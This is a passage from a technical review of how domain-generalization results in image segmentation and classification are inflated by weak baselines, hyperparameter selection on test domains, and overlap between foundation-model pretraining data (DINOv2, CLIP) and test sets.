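WildNet's baseline scores about as high as CSG does with its special training. GCISG improves more over its own baseline than WildNet does, but its final score is 5.6 points lower. Measured from WildNet's baseline, GCISG's gain would be 3.9 points instead of 12.3.

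Some of the variation comes from the choice of network. WildNet builds on DeepLabV3+, a later design than the DeepLabV2 used for ASG and CSG. But DRPC uses FCN, which is older than either, and its baseline is 6.6 points above that of ASG and CSG. Bahmani and colleagues blame inconsistent training schedules, which they found hard to reproduce. They raised their own DeepLabV1 baseline to 31.0 by training longer and randomly cropping, blurring and recolouring the images.

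The 14.2-point gain that Bahmani and colleagues report for self-adaptation also depends on the baseline. Their method makes rescaled, flipped and grey copies of each test image, treats the network's confident predictions as temporary labels, and trains on them for ten steps before labelling the image. Blending the training averages with those of the test image brings the Cityscapes score to 37.5. Averaging the predictions over the copies, an old technique that works with most networks, raises it to 42.6. Training on each image adds only 2.6 points more. Bahmani and colleagues report this smaller gain too, but they list the 14.2-point gain beside those of other methods.

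Some papers still use weak baselines. Eisenhardt and colleagues report a Cityscapes baseline of 23.5 for a ResNet-50 network, lower than any in the table, so their method's score of 40.8 is a gain of 17 points. In another experiment, they used a ResNet-50 network with a different output stage. Adding only random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue to ordinary training raised its average over the three targets from 31.5 to 37.9, and the full method reached 40.7. About 70% of the gain therefore came from a standard augmentation that could have been part of the baseline. For a transformer, the same augmentation accounted for only about a quarter of the gain, so the repainted images do help.

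### What happened in classification when everyone followed the same rules

Research on image classification had the same problem, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) addressed it by retraining every method themselves. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

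They chose between the 20 combinations in three ways, and these were the average accuracies:

| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any model-selection rule, but choosing models by test-domain labels raised the score of ordinary training by 1.9 points.

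Comparing methods under different rules for choosing settings can reverse a result. Invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features that work equally well in every training domain, scored 66.0 with settings chosen on held-out training-domain images and 69.2 with settings chosen on the test domain. Ordinary training scored 67.0, so the method would appear either one point worse or two points better. Most of the difference between its two scores comes from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, where its accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. On the other six datasets, it trails ordinary training even with the unfair advantage of settings chosen on the test domain.

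Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers, since some specialised methods might improve with other networks or augmentations. Their result doesn't directly apply to street scenes, where most methods are trained on a single synthetic dataset and have reported gains of around ten points. Segmentation appears to have no equivalent study in which one team retrains all the main methods under the same rules.

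One objection to choosing checkpoints by source accuracy is that the source images are a poor guide to the target. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that misleading cues in the source data can favour the wrong checkpoint, so the reported results may understate what a method can do. Better rules that avoid target labels are hard to find. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested one over 540 runs. Compared with choosing by source accuracy, it slightly improved average target accuracy but lost at least a point in 14% of the runs.

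### One choice for several targets

Developers who choose settings by looking at scores on the target domains can inflate the reported accuracy. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this inflation shrinks when the same settings must be used for several test domains. The researchers trained classifiers on three domains and tested them on three others. Choosing settings separately for each test domain inflated average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points, depending on the domains. Using one choice for all three reduced the inflation by 35% to 79%, because settings that suit one domain by chance rarely suit the others.

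They also recommend starting from weights pretrained without category labels, or from random weights, because labelled pretraining images may resemble the test domain. After they changed both the pretraining and the number of test domains, the method Fishr fell from third of ten to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. The changes in rank exaggerate the differences in performance, since Fishr finished only 0.3 points behind ordinary training, which ranked sixth. SWAD ranked first in every version of the protocol, so its advantage was large enough to hold across them.

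### Tuning on labels the method should not have

Unsupervised domain adaptation, a related field, trains models on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. This is meant to avoid labelling the target images, but developers still have to choose settings. *SALUDA* (2023), which adapts models that label laser-scanner data, reports that earlier work had relaxed the rules by tuning on labelled target data. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that a re-evaluation of this literature found that most published code did not choose models consistently or fairly.

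When settings are chosen using labelled target images, someone without those labels can't reproduce the score. *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) tests how many labelled target images are enough to choose good settings, using between 1 and 100. With too few, the results varied widely, and some methods were much more sensitive than others. A team with enough labelled images could also train on them, so a fair comparison should allow the baseline to do the same.

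Several researchers have tried to choose settings without any target labels. In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) assume that a good model should represent target examples of the same class similarly. For each example, they turn its similarities to the others into probabilities and compute the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how dense the example's neighbourhood is. They report that this works for choosing the settings and the length of training, including in segmentation. *SALUDA* tested simpler criteria and found that accuracy on source data favoured the model that had adapted least. This is unsurprising, because a model that hardly changes stays accurate on the source data.

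*Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still follows the standard protocol, with Cityscapes as the only target. *VFM-UDA++* (2025) also tests adapted models on datasets not used for adaptation. As a reference point, it trains a model on many labelled real datasets, excluding Cityscapes, and tests it on Cityscapes, which shows what is achievable without target images.

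### Extra real images in training

A strict reading of the synthetic-to-real protocol allows no real photographs in training, but many methods use them. DRPC, for example, changes the style of game images to match real photographs, and other methods use ImageNet pictures or street scenes from the web. Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that using these photographs gives such methods a significant advantage, makes comparisons less scientific and avoids the actual problem, because the photographs substitute for the target domain.

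They also call the use of extra unlabelled photographs "pragmatically reasonable", since such photographs are cheap and a company building a driving system would have no reason to ignore them. The extra data are legitimate if the aim is to find the best system, but a test of whether a training method works should give competing methods the same photographs. Even without the extra photographs, the methods are rarely free of real data, since nearly all these networks start from weights pretrained on real images.

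How much the photographs help also depends on how they are used. Eisenhardt and colleagues repainted GTA5 images in styles taken from 10,000 paintings, from GTA5 itself, or from the target datasets. The paintings gave the best average score, even though the target datasets were also the ones used for testing. This was one technique on a small network, but it suggests that variety can matter more than realism when repainting images. Image generators are harder to classify. *IELDG* (2025) adds 5,000 images made with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures from the web, so it adds no photographs directly but does add information from many of them.

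### Which rules current papers follow

Most recent work on domain generalization follows the first rule. *Exploring Probabilistic Modeling Beyond Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trains on one dataset and tests on four others. *Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025) includes IDD among its datasets, and *FedS2R* (2025) tests on five real datasets, including IDD and ACDC. Eisenhardt and colleagues also follow the second rule, explicitly averaging the same model's scores on all three targets.

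The rules about selection have had less effect. Eisenhardt and colleagues chose two settings in "preliminary experiments" without naming a validation set, and they designed their method by comparing scores on the three target datasets.

Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, published in October, make it possible to see how much such choices matter. Their method combines two foundation models. When trained on Cityscapes, it averages 73.04 on BDD100K and Mapillary, compared with 71.97 for the best earlier method. One of its settings is the number of learned vectors that combine information from the two models. Bai and colleagues tried four values, compared the results on BDD100K and Mapillary, and kept the best:

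| Number of vectors | Average on the two targets | Lead over the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72.49 | 0.52 |
| 48 | 72.38 | 0.41 |
| 64 (chosen) | 73.04 | 1.07 |
| 128 | 72.04 | 0.07 |

The method leads with all four values, so choosing one by target scores did not alone create its lead, but it may have doubled it. The paper also chose a filter setting by target scores, and the three values tried gave results up to 0.29 points apart. On the benchmark where models train on GTA5, the method's lead is 0.13 points.

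Even if the competing methods had the same advantage, the ranking might not be fair. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert found that rankings hardly changed when they tuned every model on ordinary test data. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose every method's settings on the test domain instead of the training domains, invariant risk minimization rose from eighth of nine methods to second. Readers can judge whether a comparison is fair only if the papers state how the developers chose their models, as the fourth rule requires.

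## Audits of pretraining data: has the model already seen the target domain?

A team can follow every rule for model selection and still test its model on scenes that aren't new to the network. When researchers started from ImageNet weights and trained on video game images, the network had seen few real streets. Many teams now start from a foundation model trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where street photographs are common.

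The pretraining data may contain a test image itself or a near copy, such as a crop of it or the next frame of the same video. Both are leakage, like duplicates within one dataset but on a larger scale, and auditors can look for them by comparing images. In domain contamination, the pretraining data contain no copies of the test images but do contain others of the same kind, such as thousands of photographs of German streets when the test set also shows German streets. It is then wrong to say that the model generalized to an unseen domain. Domain contamination is harder to audit than leakage because someone has to decide which images belong to the domain.

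### A million images that resemble Cityscapes

DINOv2, the foundation model behind the winning BRAVO entry, is a good case to study because its method is published. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) started with more than a billion images from web pages. They removed near copies within this pool, then images that closely resembled a training or test image from the benchmarks they planned to use, leaving 744 million.

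They then used the benchmarks' training images to select web images. A network converted every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images that look alike. They grouped the web images into 100,000 clusters by embedding. If more than three training images from a small benchmark belonged to a cluster, they took 10,000 web images from that cluster. They kept at most a million images per benchmark so that no benchmark would dominate.

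| Dataset | Training images | Web images retrieved | Images added to the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 1,390,000 | 1,000,000 |
| KITTI | 23,158 | 3,700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| ADE20K | 20,210 | 20,720,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mapillary street-level sequences | 1,434,262 | none | 1,434,262 |

The Cityscapes total corresponds to 139 clusters, compared with 2,072 for the more varied ADE20K. Images from the Mapillary sequences, a place-recognition dataset, were added directly. Together, the three street datasets account for 3.4 million of the corpus's 142 million images, or 2.4%. This only approximates the share of street scenes, because some retrieved images may show something else and searches for other benchmarks probably added more street scenes.

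Suppose a team adds a segmentation layer to DINOv2, trains on GTA5 and reports a score on Cityscapes. The labels come only from the game, but DINOv2 was pretrained partly on a million real photographs chosen because they resemble Cityscapes training images. The experiment is therefore closer to unsupervised domain adaptation, which allows unlabelled target images, than to a test on an unseen domain.

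DINOv2 may not have seen the test images, because Oquab and colleagues used the Cityscapes training images only as queries to retrieve similar photographs and tried to remove near copies of the test images. It learns from images without labels, so it can't have memorized any Cityscapes label maps. We can't tell from the recipe how much the score would fall without the retrieved photographs.

The other usual targets, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, are not among the benchmarks that Oquab and colleagues list, so they did not filter out copies of images from either dataset. The Mapillary sequences and Vistas also come from the same photo-sharing service. Comparing them directly would show whether they share pictures or places.

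### Newer models use similar recipes

*DINOv3* (2025) describes the selection of 1,689 million images from a pool of public Instagram posts for balanced coverage of visual concepts. It compares the final data mixture with the raw pool and with datasets curated by clustering alone or retrieval alone. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025), which presents a rival model, criticizes DINOv2 and DINOv3 for "excessive benchmark-centric data curation". According to the paper, their makers used benchmark images as queries and also added benchmark training images directly, including images from ImageNet and Mapillary, sometimes repeating them up to 100 times.

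In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (July 2026) reused the DINOv2 recipe to select about 161 million images, mostly from a pool of two billion web pictures. They used Cityscapes and ADE20K, among other datasets, as queries, and added 1.46 million Mapillary street images directly. They computed the embeddings with a DINOv2 network, so the selection depended partly on a model that had already trained on Cityscapes-like pictures.

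Fu and colleagues argue that their model's good results come from its training method rather than better data, because DINOv3 used about ten times as many images. That may be right as a comparison between the two models, but it doesn't show whether both benefit from training on the kinds of scenes used to test them.

### The jump in scores with foundation models

The survey by Schwonberg and Gottschalk shows how much scores rose when domain generalization moved to foundation models. These are some of its results, averaged over the three usual targets:

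| Method | Network | Pretraining | Trained on GTA5 | Trained on SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDS | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 48.0 | 40.9 |
| IBAFormer | MiT-B5 | ImageNet | 54.8 | 48.7 |
| CMFormer | Swin-L | ImageNet | 55.1 | 40.4 |
| tqdm | EVA02-L | CLIP | 66.1 | 55.1 |
| FADA | ViT-L | DINOv2 | 66.1 | 48.6 |
| SoRA | ViT-L | DINOv2 | 68.3 | not listed |

CSDS has the best score of any ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, and SoRA is 20.3 points ahead of it. About seven of those points could come from using a transformer instead of a ResNet, since the transformers in the second and third rows were also pretrained on ImageNet. The other 13 could come from larger networks, a different pretraining method, more varied data, better ways of adapting the network, or overlap with the target domain, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

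Pretraining on images of real streets does not seem to be enough by itself for a high score. The training data for CLIP, a foundation model trained to match web images with their captions, almost certainly include many streets. Yet FAMix, which uses a ResNet-101 pretrained as part of CLIP, scores 49.3, only 1.3 points above CSDS.

FADA leads IBAFormer by 11.3 points when both train on GTA5, but the two are nearly tied when they train on SYNTHIA. DINOv2 had seen the same real streets in both cases, so its pretraining seems to help only if the labelled source images are good enough. Schwonberg and Gottschalk point to SYNTHIA's smaller size, unusual viewpoints and poorer rendering. The methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive, and overlap could still have a large effect on the GTA5 results.

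The BRAVO winners' comparison of two networks of the same size with different pretraining is a better test, but it shows the effect of the pretraining as a whole. Measuring the effect of the street scenes alone would require repeating the pretraining without them. Nobody appears to have done this for DINOv2, so the share of the jump that comes from overlap is unknown.

### Removing near copies from CLIP's training data

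Researchers have run the equivalent experiment on CLIP. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, without training on labelled examples. It does unusually well on sketches and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. These used to count as a severe distribution shift because ImageNet contains mostly photographs, but CLIP's training images, which come from the web, include many drawings.

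In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether the closest matches between training and test images explain CLIP's success. They found near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with a near copy in its training data and 35% of those without a similar counterpart.

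That difference could arise because common subjects are both easier to recognize and more likely to have copies, so the researchers changed the training data and retrained the model. Let s(t, x) be the similarity of a test image t and a training image x. For each t, they removed every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > max s(t, z)

where z runs over the ImageNet training images. What remains of LAION is no closer to any test image than ImageNet is. They also added the ImageNet training images to the data, so the closest match to each test image was equally close in both.

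Removing near copies of the test sketches from CLIP's training data eliminated 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the line fitted to models trained only on ImageNet, a model with CLIP's accuracy on photographs should classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. Near copies therefore explain roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage on sketches. In a separate run for ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as paintings and cartoons, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

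Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that training images closely matching the test images were not the main reason for CLIP's success, but other images from the same domain remained in the training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and many other things. A model can learn from the remaining sketches how lines on white paper represent an object.

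### Removing every rendition

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending mainly on whether the image had the fine texture of a photograph. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the threshold for accepting an image as natural so that 98% of the accepted images were classified correctly. This gave them 57 million photographs and a separate set of 16 million renditions.

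They also cleaned the test sets, because several collections that were supposed to contain only renditions included photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of the same size. The scores are average accuracies on the cleaned test sets:

| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
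| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly better on photographs, so it wasn't simply a worse model. The ratio between the two models' accuracies hardly changed across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The photographs-only model scored 17.8% on the cleaned test sets but 22.0% on the original ones, because some of the original "renditions" were photographs.

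The two experiments are consistent because they removed different images. When the researchers applied their classifiers to the 2023 dataset with near copies removed for six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, compared with 7.9% before. The filtering had removed the renditions most like the test images but left millions of others for CLIP to train on. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence that CLIP doesn't depend mainly on near copies, and the 2024 result is good evidence that it depends on having seen the domain.

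DINOv2's data is filtered the same way as in the 2023 experiment. The filter removes images that are very similar to a Cityscapes test image but leaves other photographs of city streets, which the retrieval step then selects for. Because it removes only near copies, the filter can't prevent domain contamination.

The size of the effect may be quite different for streets. A sketch lacks most of a photograph's texture, while a street scene has much the same texture as other outdoor photographs. A model that had never seen a street might still have learned useful features from parks, cars and buildings, and training on GTA5 would teach it how streets are laid out. Removing renditions also didn't hurt performance on unusual photographs of ImageNet's classes, so the experiment provides no evidence that robustness to shifts between photographs depends on renditions. It didn't test what happens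 when the pretraining data lacks the domain of those unusual photographs.

### Removing test images instead

Retraining is expensive, so in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) left CLIP unchanged and removed test images instead. OpenAI has not released CLIP's full training data, so they compared the test images with YFCC100M, a large Flickr collection that they describe as a subset of that data. They computed embeddings with one of the CLIP networks and removed any test image whose similarity to a YFCC100M image exceeded a threshold.

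On the remaining images, accuracy fell for ImageNetV2 (Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set) but rose for Stylized ImageNet, whose textures are artificially altered. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap may explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. Overlap with ImageNetV2 is plausible because its images also come from Flickr.

Scoring CLIP on reduced test sets is weaker evidence than retraining. Test images that resemble many web photographs may be typical examples of their class, which are easier for any model, like the plainer photographs in Recht and colleagues' alternative test sets. A model that had not trained on YFCC100M could be scored on the same reduced test sets to check this. If its accuracy fell as much as CLIP's, the removed images were easy, and the drop would not be evidence of overlap.

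### The closest experiment on segmentation

No published experiment appears to have removed street scenes from a foundation model's pretraining data and measured the effect on segmentation. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, where they used the DINOv2 method to train networks on two billion general web images not selected for similarity to segmentation benchmarks. On ADE20K, these networks were competitive with the original DINOv2, and better in one version of the test.

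So a model can do well on ADE20K without a corpus built around benchmarks. But Fan and colleagues used many more images and networks of up to seven billion parameters, compared with 1.1 billion for the largest DINOv2, which could have made up for less suitable data. They also note that DINOv2's data correlate more closely with the standard benchmarks. More importantly for domain contamination, two billion web images surely include plenty of rooms and streets like those in ADE20K, so Fan and colleagues changed only how often such scenes appear.

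*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) points to DINOv2's own comparisons, in which curating the data mattered even more than adding more images. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of street scenes either, because the corpus was curated using more than twenty datasets as queries at once.

Computing time is one likely reason for the gap. A single pretraining run of the largest DINOv2 network takes about 22,000 GPU-hours, while the CLIP experiments took several days on a machine with up to eight GPUs. Another is the difficulty of deciding which images to remove. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to decide whether a photograph with a large drawing in it was natural. For street scenes, researchers would have to decide whether to count a wedding party on a pavement or a parked car in an advertisement.

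### What should count as robustness?

One response is to accept broad pretraining as a legitimate way to make models robust. Oquab and colleagues included as many datasets as possible to cover many domains, although they kept some aside for testing. A company that wants its cars to recognize pedestrians in Mumbai has no reason to prefer a model that has never seen an Indian street. For such a user, a high score on a contaminated target is still useful if the pretraining data also cover the conditions in which the model will be used, but it is a poor guide to performance in conditions that are rare on the web.

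Researchers don't apply this view consistently. Schwonberg and Gottschalk object to adding real photographs during training, yet they treat methods built on DINOv2 as a promising new direction. DINOv2's corpus also contains real photographs, which someone else added at an earlier stage.

In *Set Pivot Learning*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) propose redefining the task so that researchers stop calling the target domain unseen, because it is hard to establish whether a foundation model has seen it. They divide data into a "knowledge set", which contains all the labelled data available for training, and an "application set", which represents the conditions of use. This describes current practice more accurately, but it gives up the question domain generalization was meant to answer. Without limits on the training data, a team could also outperform others by collecting more of it.

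To test CLIP on less familiar data, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* trains it further on ImageNet and evaluates it on 33 datasets, ranked by how much their images and class names differ from ImageNet's. Accuracy fell as this difference grew (correlation −0.76), but the difference in images alone had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.10). The ranking measures distance from ImageNet rather than from CLIP's original training data, so a dataset ranked as distant can still show something common on the web that CLIP has already seen.

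The same paper tries to make CLIP forget a domain, which takes much less compute than retraining. The researchers trained CLIP until its features no longer distinguished images in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and paintings, from random noise. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a control given the same additional training without the forgetting step. But accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by only 0.8 points, so CLIP seems to have forgotten DomainNet more than it forgot sketches in general. Accuracy on the 33 other datasets also fell, by 4.2 points on average. This kind of forgetting is therefore a doubtful substitute for retraining without the domain.

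Researchers could test a foundation model on street scenes filmed after its makers had finished collecting their data. The model couldn't have seen those images, but a new image of a rainy street in Zurich would still belong to a familiar domain. Finding an unfamiliar domain requires searching the pretraining data, which is possible for LAION but not for a private collection. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* recommends selecting pretraining data as little as possible, because models built around current benchmarks may be fragile in future conditions. This would reduce the models' advantage on those benchmarks, but street scenes would still be a familiar domain.

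Researchers who only want to compare training methods can avoid part of the problem by giving every method the same pretrained network. For example, Rein and SoRA both adapt a DINOv2 network of the same size, and they average 64.3 and 68.3, respectively, after training on GTA5. Differences in pretraining data can't explain that 4-point gap, but they could explain part of SoRA's lead over CSDS. Even so, SoRA works by preserving most of what the network learned in pretraining, which is a better strategy if the pretraining data included streets. The ranking might change in a domain that was absent from the pretraining data.
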